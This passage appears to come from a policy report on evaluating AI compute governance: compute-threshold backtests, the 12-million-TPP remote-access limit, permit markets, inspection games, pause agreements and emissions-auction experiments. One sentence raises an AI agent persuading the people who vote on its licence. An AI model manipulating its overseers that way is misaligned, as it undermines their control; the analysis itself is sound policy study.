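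The published checks include five models that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method put two of them above that threshold. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for a Llama-3 model that used 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both checks correctly placed the one model that was above the threshold. Seven results are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate, but they show that ordinary errors are large enough to change how many models are counted as above the threshold.

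If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the average size that these checks found, Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵ from its scores, would have about a one-in-three chance of being below 10²⁵. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, the chance would be about one in ten. An evaluator can draw a plausible value for each model, count how many exceed the limit, and repeat this a thousand times, rather than sorting each model into "over" or "under" once. The resulting range of counts reflects the uncertainty in the estimates, so it is a better basis for a staffing plan than the single number 33.

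The curve also tends to overstate how much compute recent models used, because better training methods mean that a recent model can match an older one's scores with less. For this reason, the researchers declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores. Other estimates depend on judgment. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out to 8.4 × 10²⁴. The list instead gives 1.0 × 10²⁵, on the assumption that the model used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

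These errors matter less once a law is in force, since developers know their own compute and would have to report it. They would still matter to an agency looking for firms that failed to report.

### Working out what 12 million TPP allows

The remote-access rule's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to the speed of equipment, so we have to convert speed into total computation to compare it with a training threshold.

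Dividing the limit of 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so the limit allows at most 757 chips. That is slightly more than the 750 that The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch.

Because TPP is speed times bit length, dividing the whole allowance by 16 gives its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a training run, the speed is 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a quarter of the EU threshold and about 2% of California's.

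Utilisation is the least certain input. The 90-day total would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 2.9 × 10²⁴ at 50%, and neither figure changes the overall result. Running the chips for longer makes more difference. They would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 386 days but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

Newer chips barely affect the result because the limit is on total speed, so fewer of the faster chips fit under it. The January 2026 licence rule in the Federal Register applies to certain chips with a TPP below 21,000. At that ceiling, 571 chips fit under the 12 million limit. With a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100, only 303 would fit, and they would do the same 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of 16-bit work in 90 days.

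The bit length of the numbers used in training matters more. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same either way. A developer who could train entirely in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would get 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the same allowance in 90 days. If the training threshold counts operations the same way whatever their bit length, the developer would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 193 days.

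We can backtest the limit on models that Chinese companies have already trained, using Epoch AI's compute figures. The table shows how long each model would have taken to train on one cluster exactly at the limit, at 40% utilisation.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Days in 16-bit | Days in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 39 | 19 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 116 | 58 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 305 | 152 |
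| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 424 | 212 |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 463 | 231 |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 965 | 482 |

The limit works fairly well if officials want to keep barred companies from renting enough compute to train a model like Doubao-pro, since few companies would wait more than a year for a single run. It wouldn't have stopped anyone from training DeepSeek-V2 or Qwen-2. Whether that counts as a miss depends on the rule's purpose, so the evaluator needs to define a miss before counting them.

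The allowance is also small next to modern sites. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is over 900 times the allowance. A foreign site of that size could exceed it by renting out little more than 0.1% of its capacity. A list of clusters by size is therefore little help in predicting which ones the rule would catch, because the rule depends on who the tenants are.

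Applying the limit to real sites also raises the question of whether it covers each company separately or all of them together. For example, a data centre might rent 5 million TPP to each of three separate Chinese companies. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to access for "a company", which would leave this data centre below it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) uses "companies", which suggests a combined total of 15 million. Lawyers' summaries can't settle this, so an evaluator would have to check the legal text or ask BIS. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key issues for industry to raise in comments.

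### Is training compute still a good sign of capability?

Epoch AI calls training compute a "useful proxy" for what a model can do, citing its link with benchmark scores. Critics reply that the link is weakening.

Inference-time compute is the processing a model uses to answer, rather than to learn. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, so they can do better on hard tasks without a correspondingly larger training run. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the large model and 3 × 10²⁴ on the small one, a 10²⁵ threshold misses the small one unless the rule also counts the large model's compute. The third reason is the algorithmic progress mentioned earlier. If it halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ two years later,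 close to what a cluster at the 12-million-TPP limit delivers in 90 days.

Epoch AI's own methods give the critics some support. It won't infer the compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their scores, because their heavy use of inference may change the relationship between the two. It also thinks the smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who relies on a compute threshold makes the reverse inference, from compute to capability, which will also be unreliable for reasoning models if their scores are a poor guide to their compute.

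Defenders of compute thresholds answer that a threshold is only a first filter. It identifies, before training begins, which models deserve a closer look, without assuming that every model above 10²⁵ FLOP is dangerous. Evaluators can then test those models and exempt the harmless ones from further duties.

This is a good answer to complaints about needless catches, which lead only to an unnecessary evaluation. It does much less to answer complaints about misses, because nobody evaluates a model that the filter let through. The critics' three reasons are all reasons to expect more misses. So the dispute is about how many capable models are now below the threshold, and how fast that number is growing.

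A backtest could measure whether a compute threshold still covers the highest-scoring models as time passes. For each half-year, the evaluator would take the ten models that score highest on the independent standard and count how many exceed the threshold. If all ten did in early 2024 but only six did in late 2026, the threshold would be failing as a filter, whatever its other advantages.

The mid-2025 list includes o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, which were among the strongest models of the time. However, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are on the list partly because they performed well, and the compute figures for some other entries come directly from benchmark scores. Using these models to show that capable models have high compute would therefore be circular. The evaluator should rely on models whose compute is known from other evidence, but only nine of the 33 are labelled "high-precision",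 and none of those nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

If the rule misses many models, lowering the threshold is an inefficient way to catch them. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would almost certainly include the small reasoning models, but also hundreds of others. It would probably be better to keep the compute filter, add a second trigger, such as a score on a capability test, and backtest the two together. The second trigger would work only after training, so it would lose some of the early warning that makes compute attractive.

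### Past developers were not trying to avoid the rule

Every count so far assumes that developers would have trained the same models if the rule had existed. Most of them had no reason to stay below a threshold that didn't exist yet. A backtest will therefore usually overestimate how many models a rule would cover once developers know about it and can adjust.

Evaluators can get a rough idea of the difference by letting the past cases adapt. Suppose that every developer who could have got below 10²⁵ FLOP by halving its compute had done so. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates, nine would disappear and 16 would remain. A backtest that reported "between 16 and 25" would be more useful than one that reported 25, although halving is itself only a guess. (The section on full adoption takes up how people adapt to rules more generally.)

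The estimates are too rough to show whether developers have adapted to the EU's threshold by keeping new models just below it. The average error is a factor of 2.2, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily appear at 4 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵, and a cluster just below the threshold would not be visible. A regulator with exact figures from developers could detect one, provided that developers below the threshold also had to report.

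The TPP limit is easier to adapt to, because a data centre can rearrange its customers without retraining anything. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and BIS may want that separation. But five unconnected sites just below the limit could together rent out almost 60 million TPP, and a backtest on the site list from the day before the rule took effect would have missed them all. Their customers couldn't easily use that computing for one large training run, but they could use it for several smaller runs or to serve finished models.

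## Modelling permits, caps and inspections

A backtest holds behaviour fixed, but firms under a cap would trade, hoard, cheat or move work elsewhere. An evaluator can use a model to work out these responses from stated assumptions about what each party wants and can do. A result that disappears when one doubtful assumption changes is of little use to a regulator, so evaluators spend much of their effort finding out which results are that fragile.

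| Type of model | Question it answers | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium model | What would a permit cost, and who would end up holding it? | What each firm would pay for extra compute |
| Game theory | Does cheating pay, given how others respond? | Gains, penalties and chances of detection |
| Agent-based model | What happens when many firms adapt at once? | The rules by which each firm learns or copies others |
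| Forecasting model | How long would a cap delay a given capability? | How compute and AI assistance turn into progress |

### Building a model and checking it

1. Write down the parties, their options, what each one knows and what each one gains or loses.
2. Calibrate the model, which means choosing its numbers so that it reproduces known facts.
3. Vary the assumptions, first one at a time and then together, and record which conclusions change.
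4. Use the model to predict data that played no part in step 2.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates the AI industry under compute limits over 20 years. It calibrates the simulation using measured scaling laws (which relate a model's performance to its compute), standard macroeconomic benchmarks and constraints from its own theory. It also uses the simulation to test that theory, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than the calibration makes it seem.

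The fourth step is the hardest. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) reports that economists consider empirical validation a central weakness of agent-based models. It also cites the standard remedies: checking the code, varying the inputs, comparing results with exact solutions where they exist, and testing against real data.

Nobody has run a market in compute permits, so a model of one can't be tested against permit data. But an evaluator could fit the model of firms' demand for compute to rental prices up to the end of 2025, then test how well it predicts the amount they rented in 2026. A model that fails to predict how firms respond to ordinary price changes is unlikely to predict how they would respond to a cap.

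### A permit market with two firms

Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits, each allowing a firm to run 1,000 advanced chips for a year, and gives 50 to each of two firms. Firm A would pay up to $9 million for one more permit, while Firm B would lose $3 million by giving one up. Each further permit is worth $0.1 million less to A, and giving it up costs B $0.1 million more.

Both firms gain from trading as long as A values the next permit more than B does. After A has bought 30 permits from B, both value the next one at $6 million. If neither firm can influence the price, it settles at $6 million, and A ends up with 80 permits and B with 20. The trade makes the two firms $90 million better off in total. It doesn't change their total compute use, which the cap sets.

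If B can set the price, it gains most by raising it to $7 million and selling only 20 permits, a third fewer than before. B's gain rises from $45 million to $60 million, A's falls from $45 million to $20 million, and their joint gain falls by $10 million. If A can set the price instead, it also stops at 20 permits but lowers the price to $5 million each.

A dominant firm may also buy permits to weaken its rival. Suppose this motive makes each permit that B gives up worth an extra $2 million to A. A then buys 40 permits at $7 million each and ends up with 90% of the total. Twice as many permits change hands as when B restricted its sales, but the price is the same, so a regulator who watched only the price could not tell the two problems apart.

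Few companies train frontier models, so an evaluator should account for market power from the start. Laboratory auctions can show whether people bid as the economic model predicts. The evaluator should also check the size of the cap. If permits cost nothing, these two firms would use 220 between them, so a cap of 220 or more would make permits worthless, much as over-allocation did early in the European carbon market.

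### What the permit proposals prove

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for inference (running finished models for customers) to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They prove that a firm facing a permit price uses less computation than it would without one.

In the proof, a model's error falls as 1/xᵏ, where x is the amount of computation and k is a positive constant. Each unit of computation costs a, so the firm's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). A permit price b raises the cost of each unit to a + b, even for a firm with spare permits, because it could sell any permit it doesn't use. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the permit price cuts the firm's use of computation from 10 units to about 7.1, or by 29%.

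The proof is correct, but it covers a single firm and takes the permit price as given. The paper's graphs plot the same formula and do not simulate a market, in which every seller needs a buyer. If all firms are identical and hold permits for 10 units each, then at a price of 0.01 they all want to sell and nobody wants to buy. The price falls to zero and use returns to 10. Issuing permits for only 8 units each would reduce use to 8 but also leave every firm slightly worse off than with no scheme. The finding that a participating firm can gain therefore depends on other firms being willing to buy its permits.

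The allocation rule causes a second problem. The proof assumes each firm's allowance is fixed, but the proposal bases it partly on how much computation the firm performs. A firm that computes more could therefore receive more permits later. Firms would still gain from using less energy per operation, but total computation might not fall.

The proposal also exempts training. A company that ran short of inference permits could switch some chips to training new AI models, which would worry a safety regulator even if it saved no energy. The model has only one use for compute, so it cannot represent this switch.

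In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes permits for high-stakes training runs, with an overall cap and random audits. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. With a multiplier of 0.8, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Christoph argues by analogy with carbon markets and bank regulation, without a formal model or simulation, and acknowledges that developers might split up their runs to stay below the threshold and that high-stakes runs would be difficult to define.

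If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, the same permits would cover 25% more compute, so the regulator has to decide whether to cap compute or risk. For firm A, with 80 permits at $6 million each, a 10% reduction in the multiplier would save $48 million a year, which gives it a strong reason to pressure the evaluators. Christoph also expects trading to send compute to its highest-value uses, which holds when firms take the permit price as given but not when a dominant firm buys permits to keep them from a rival.

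In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, countries adopt a broader cap. They limit the total production of robots and compute, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Ownership of the machines stays concentrated, but the proceeds are shared. The paper leaves market structure unspecified by design and makes no quantitative predictions, so it can't show what the permits would cost or whether one company would buy most of them.

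*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models licences for AI agents already in use. People whom an agent affects pledge money either to authorise it or to halt it. The mechanism takes the square root of each pledge, adds up the roots on each side and squares the total, so that broad support counts for more than wealth. Five supporters pledging 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent pledging 36 scores 36. If support is high enough and exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of compute, below a safety ceiling that no pledge can raise.

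The outcome provably follows this weighted support if everyone's preferences are common knowledge and each person has one verified identity. Without the second assumption, the lone opponent could pose as four people pledging 9 each, which would raise the opposing score to (4 × 3)² = 144 and flip the result. The paper does not settle what happens when the agent persuades the people who vote on it. It also excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm from the mechanism's scope, so the mechanism is not a substitute for controls on frontier training.

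### When cheating stops paying

All of these permit schemes need a way to catch firms that exceed their permits. Suppose a firm gains $10 million by cheating, faces a $50 million penalty if inspectors catch it, and has an 80% chance of detection in any inspection. If p is the chance of an inspection, its expected profit from cheating is

10 − p × 0.8 × 50 = 10 − 40p (in millions of dollars).

Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of an inspection, p, reaches 25%. This assumes that a firm keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. If it also has to give the gain back, an inspection chance of about 21% is enough.

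The 25% figure is sensitive to all three inputs:

| Change to the example | Inspection chance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Detection falls to 40% | 50% |
| Courts halve the penalty | 50% |
| The gain is $30 million | 75% |
| The gain is $50 million | No rate is high enough |

In the last case, even if an inspection is certain, the expected penalty is only $40 million. A lead in frontier AI could be worth billions, so fines that deter ordinary fraud may be far too small. Revoking a firm's permits might work better, because the loss grows with the value of the firm's AI business.

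The detection rate also depends on how violators choose to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will pick the part of a system where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors catch 80% of falsified chip logs but only 30% of hidden sites, the evaluator should use 30% as the detection rate, which raises the required inspection chance to 67%.

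Even a small gap in coverage can matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the plan's inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 15,000 untraced for every million. If those 15,000 were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they could together perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the EU threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims, based on a single analysis, that inspectors could detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That analysis does not establish the smallest site they could detect, so it is unclear whether they would find the 15,000 chips if these were split evenly between two sites.

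*How to Catch a GPU* also covers only detection and doesn't specify what response would deter violations. In the formula above, halving the penalty weakens deterrence as much as halving the detection rate, so a study that measures only detection cannot show that a scheme deters anyone.

So far, the inspection rate has been fixed. Suppose instead that the agency chooses it, each inspection costs $1 million, and the agency values each catch at $10 million. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is at least 12.5%, since 0.125 × 0.8 × 10 = 1. In equilibrium, the firm cheats 12.5% of the time and the agency inspects 25% of the time.

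If lawmakers double the penalty to $100 million, the agency needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time to deter the firm. The agency cuts inspections to that rate, and the firm still cheats 12.5% of the time. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), heavier punishment does reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts, so the paradox seems to be only partly right about people. Lawmakers can avoid it by fixing a minimum inspection rate and paying for it, rather than leaving the rate to the agency.

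### Inspections between countries

No court can fine a country that breaks an agreement to pause AI development, so the main deterrent is that its rival would find out and resume development in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, pay for monitoring and may secretly continue development. In the model, cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

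In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret effort to catch up would take less time the later it began, and one begun after 24 months would take only 5.7 months. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, in month 18.9, the burden of the monitoring needed is greater than the value of the agreement.

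How long cooperation is sustainable depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is sustainable until month 31.8, but never if it costs twice as much. Matched safety research by both countries extends the original date to month 25.5. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than any of these periods.

But those dates are a poor forecast for Plan A. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months during the pause, which would multiply it about a thousandfold over five years. Plan A's cap on compute production would presumably prevent much of that growth. If compute didn't grow at all, the time available to respond would stop shrinking. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because any growth in compute makes a late breakout faster.

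*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also supports the emphasis on response time. It considers agreements enforced by devices on chips and argues that stability depends on how much a country improves its chance of winning the race by defecting first. Verification would probably help by making a large secret lead harder to build.

### How much floors and age limits slow progress

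A government could also slow its own developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring a company to use at least 70% of its compute for inference for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with some exceptions. Publication is meant to remove the need to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would have to share the benefit with its competitors.

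Another option is to let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group developed its proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

AI Futures Project's estimate applies the floors from when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumes that companies spend the remaining 5% of compute on making models more capable, and that the safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. On these assumptions, most of the extra time from the floors comes at relatively low capability levels. The nine-month rule allows faster progress at first and slower progress later, and has a larger effect if AI would otherwise speed up AI research very quickly.

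Gan's published equations give a rough idea of the size of these effects. They cover the period from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute spent on research, multiplied by a productivity factor that rises tenfold as models improve. Companies normally spend half their compute on this research, and total compute doubles every six months.

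The floors cut the effective research share from 50% to 10%, which divides the pace at any given date and capability by √5, or about 2.2. For the nine-month rule, the calculation keeps the research share at 50% but uses the productivity of a model nine months old. The results are as follows, with the two halves referring to the scale on which Gan measures capability:

| Rule | First half (months) | Second half (months) | Total (months) |
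|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 70% and 25% floors | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Nine-month rule | 20 | 6 | 26 |

These estimates come from a different model than AI Futures Project's own, but they show the same pattern. The floors add ten months, not the 22 months that a 2.2-fold slowdown might suggest, because growth in compute offsets much of the slowdown.

Which rule gains more time depends on how much the safety research helps capabilities. If it doesn't help at all, the floors stretch the period to 33 months. If it helps as much as an extra 10% of compute would, they stretch it to only 25 months, slightly less than under the nine-month rule. If all of the safety compute improved capabilities, the total would be 21 months. Nobody knows how much the research would help, so either rule could turn out to gain more time.

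The timing of the delay is more robust. About 40% of the delay from the nine-month rule falls in the second half, compared with less than 10% for the floors. If compute stops growing, the nine-month rule's share stays at about 40% and the floors' share rises to about 25%.

AI Futures Project considers delay more valuable late than early, because the risks are higher by then and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's calibration likewise puts three quarters of the risk from full-speed development in the second half. Yet in Gan's model, if the rival country keeps racing, a limit on model age raises the global probability of catastrophe even though it lowers the leader's own, because the late slowdown lets the rival catch up just when both have very capable systems. A ceiling on monthly risk, which AI Futures Project regards as the ideal approach if done well, has the same effect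 in Gan's model.

The disagreement is mainly about how China would respond. AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down too, and that the United States could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. It estimates China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses that estimate and several others from the group as inputs, so neither analysis independently confirms the other's numbers. An evaluator should model both a rival that slows down and one that races, and report the results separately.

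The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version, in which resources move towards inference or safety work only after automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. To model this rule, an evaluator would also need to include the delay between crossing the threshold and officials noticing. At full speed, the second half of Gan's scale takes three months, so a delay of that length could use up most of the time the rule was meant to gain.

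### Many firms adapting at once

Most of the models so far have only one or two decision-makers. Agent-based models can include hundreds of firms that learn from experience. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms learning by trial and error how close they can get to a legal limit, and compares ambiguous rules with precise ones that software can check. Under precise rules, a measure of how much conduct sits near the limit rose from 0.367 to 0.411. The same measure, applied to the signal that enforcers see, rose more, from 0.281 to 0.403.

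A compute threshold is a very precise rule, so the simulation suggests that firms would cluster near it, and that replacing a vague rule with a threshold would change the compute they report more than the compute they use. But the firms are artificial, so the simulation's 2.88 million rows of data reduce random noise without adding evidence about real companies. The paper claims only that its assumptions are sufficient to produce gaming, not that precise rules are a bad idea.

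In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more spread through a population as others copy them. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide when to adopt an AI system and how often to check its outputs, and developers who choose between safe and unsafe development. Stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, but the regulators in this model do not adapt. In the inspection game above, an agency that could adapt responded to a heavier penalty by inspecting less, and cheating stayed the same. The advice to raise penalties is therefore sound only if something else keeps the agency inspecting.

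Other models let regulators make choices. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) lets them choose not to enforce the rules and has language models play the roles. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can watch the regulators. Earlier work by the same team found that regulation worked only when users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. This fits the result for penalties, since in both cases somebody has to give the regulator a reason to enforce the rules.

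In these evolutionary models, developers choose whether to behave safely rather than how much compute to buy, so the models can't predict a permit price or the effect of a cap. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the wider literature, lists as open questions how public scandals change developers' incentives and which institutions best align firms' goals with public safety. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes a design for a policy simulator that would also record side effects such as regulatory arbitrage, where firms move activity to escape a rule.

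A simulator for compute schemes would need firms that own chips, can rent more abroad and can split a job between sites. An evaluator could calibrate it on data from before October 2023, when BIS tightened its export controls, then add the new rule and compare the results with later data. If the simulated Chinese companies did not start renting chips in other countries, the model would have failed to reproduce the main way around the rule.

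## Experiments with people, tabletop exercises and simulated players

The models in the previous section rely on assumptions about how firms and officials behave. An evaluator can replace some of those assumptions with observations of people, either by paying them to trade under the proposed rules in a laboratory market or by holding a tabletop exercise. Language models can also play the firms and officials, which costs very little, but they may not act like the people they stand in for.

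### How a laboratory market works

1. The experimenter gives each participant a role, such as a firm, and a list showing what each permit is worth to that firm.
2. Participants trade over linked computers for several rounds. They earn the difference between what a permit is worth to them and what they pay for it, and take the total home in cash.
3. Other groups play the same game with one rule changed.
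4. The experimenter compares each result with the best possible one.

In a laboratory market, the experimenter can calculate exactly how much a bad rule wastes, having assigned the value of a permit to each participant. This is hard to do in a real market, where nobody knows what a permit is worth to each firm.

### The sulphur-dioxide auctions

In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began auctioning permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Buyers paid what they had bid, as is common, but the EPA matched the seller with the lowest asking price to the highest remaining bidder and paid the seller that bid.

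Suppose the remaining bids are $200, $180 and $150. One seller values a permit at $170 and asks for that amount, while a rival asks for $140. The rival gets $200 and the first seller gets $180. By asking for only $100, the first seller could have gotten $200. If several sellers lower their asks for this reason, one may end up with the $150 buyer and sell at a loss.

*EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism* (Cason and Plott 1993; journal version 1996) used twelve laboratory markets to compare the EPA's rules for trading emissions permits with a uniform-price auction, where everyone trades at one price. The uniform-price auction wasted less value, drew more honest bids, gave more accurate prices and adjusted faster when conditions changed. Under the EPA's rules, buyers and sellers both misstated what permits were worth to them, and prices were too low.

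The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a uniform price in 1994, partly because of these experiments. The EPA asked for comments on the change in 1996 and then kept its old rules (Cason 2010, *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*).

That turned out to matter less than the experiments implied. Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996), in *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, found that the flaws in the auction had no effect on market prices. By March 1996 firms had traded about 6.7 million permits privately and fewer than 0.8 million at auction. Private prices had come into line with the latest auction result around May 1994, which the paper treats as a reason to doubt that auction prices were too low. A seller who can get the market price elsewhere has no reason to ask for less.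 (Schmalensee had worked on the policy in government, so he was not a neutral party, but the trading figures are fairly decisive.)

The experiments may still have accurately predicted how the auction would work on its own. Cason partly blames the auction's rules for the fact that almost nobody except the EPA sold permits there between 2003 and 2009. But the experiments were a poor guide to the whole market because their participants could trade only in the auction. An experiment on compute permits would have the same flaw if it left out private deals between developers.

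A much smaller test had more influence. Southern California planned a permit market in which every permit would expire on the same day each year. According to Cason, a team that included Plott ran two laboratory sessions. With one expiry date, prices rose sharply when emissions were unexpectedly high and fell almost to zero when they were low. Prices were much steadier when expiry dates were staggered six months apart, and the regulator adopted the staggered dates. Two sessions are weak evidence, but the team ran them while the rules were still a proposal, whereas the EPA's auctions were already running when the auditors recommended a change.

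### The carbon auctions of the north-eastern states

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in ten US states, ran experiments before its first sale. According to RGGI's *Auction Design*, New York's energy research agency hired a team in March 2007 from the University of Virginia and Resources for the Future, a research institute.

The team's main candidates were two kinds of sealed-bid auction and a "clock" auction. In the pay-as-bid sealed auction, winners pay their own bids, while in the uniform-price version they all pay the highest losing bid. In the clock auction, the auctioneer keeps raising the price, and bidders state how many permits they want at each price, until demand no longer exceeds supply.

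Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009), in *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*, give the fullest account of the design. They recruited 324 undergraduates, who earned about $30 each for an hour and a half. Half of them played firms that needed one permit per unit of output, like gas plants, and the other half played firms that needed two, like coal plants. In the simple setting, 12 bidders competed for 60 permits and could not save or resell them. In the richer setting, six bidders competed for 30 permits, which they could save or resell, and their costs stayed the same from one auction to the next. Some of the six-person groups could also discuss their bids in a chat room.

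| Setting | Bidders | Average price | Share of possible value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 12 | $3.40 | 97.5% |
| Richer | 6 | $3.03 | 95.9% |
| Richer, with chat | 6 | $2.61 | 94.9% |

In the simple setting, the choice of auction made no significant difference. In the richer setting, the clock auction raised less money than the uniform-price auction even when bidders could not talk. When bidders could chat, the clock auction's average price was $2.29, compared with $2.77 for the uniform-price auction and $2.83 for pay-as-bid. In 38% of the clock auctions with chat, the price never rose above the minimum of $2.00. Bidders in a clock auction only have to agree on quantities, and one participant suggested that everyone simply repeat the quantity they had ended with last time.

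A regulator who tested only the simple setting would have concluded that the format didn't matter. The six-bidder results are more relevant to frontier AI because it has few large buyers of compute.

The 324 participants also provide only 45 independent observations, one per session, because people in the same session influence one another. Without chat, for example, pay-as-bid raised more than the clock in a test that used every auction, but a stricter test using one average per session, with six on each side, did not confirm the difference.

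The team's advice changed as it gathered evidence. Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues' *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances* (2007), a draft from the first phase, suggested a clock auction with a final sealed round for the first sale of each new period's permits. The final report recommended a sealed-bid auction with a uniform price. In March 2008, RGGI (2008) announced that it would start with that format but might switch to a multiple-round auction if necessary.

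One result changed again after the states had chosen the uniform-price format. In slides from February 2008, also titled *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*, Holt, Shobe and colleagues reported that chat had little effect on either sealed-bid format. The 2009 paper found that chat significantly reduced revenue in uniform-price auctions. This probably wouldn't have changed the states' choice, since the clock auction did worse and the slides show pay-as-bid prices lagging badly when demand shifted, but it would have been a reason to watch the bidders more closely.

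### An experiment for compute permits

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether large developers would use a permit market to drive out small ones. It could run an experiment in which each session has six participants and 12 rounds, with 20 permits for sale in each round. A permit covers 1,000 advanced chips for a year.

| Role | Participants | Value of each successive permit |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 2 | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
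| Small developer | 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |

If everyone bids what permits are worth to them in a uniform-price auction, each large developer buys six permits and each small one buys two, at a price of 6 points per permit. A large developer then earns 21 points a round and a small one earns 6. Paying large developers 10 cents per point and small ones 35 cents gives everyone about $25 for the session.

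The experiment varies two rules, each of which applies in half the sessions. One lets participants resell permits after the auction. The other gives each large developer a bonus of 3 for every permit by which the small developers' combined holding falls below eight, which represents the advantage of having weaker rivals.

With the bonus but no resale, large developers earn less if they squeeze out rivals. If both bid enough to take a seventh permit, the price of every permit they buy rises to 8, and each earns 13 a round instead of 21. With resale, a seventh permit is worth 6 + 3 = 9 to a large developer, and a small developer would sell its second permit for anything above 8. Each large developer can therefore buy one more permit privately without raising the price of the others.

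The two large developers would then hold 70% of the permits instead of 60%, yet the market would still achieve 98% of the possible value. Measuring only efficiency would miss this concentration, so the experimenter should also record who ends up with the permits. A purchase limit might not prevent it either. The RGGI team advised that no bidder should buy more than 33% of the permits in an auction, but here each large developer would buy only 30% at auction and still end up with 35%.

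These predictions are theoretical, and participants might act differently, for example by buying extra permits to resell. Running six sessions of each of the four versions would require 144 participants and about $4,500 in payments, including a $6 fee each for turning up.

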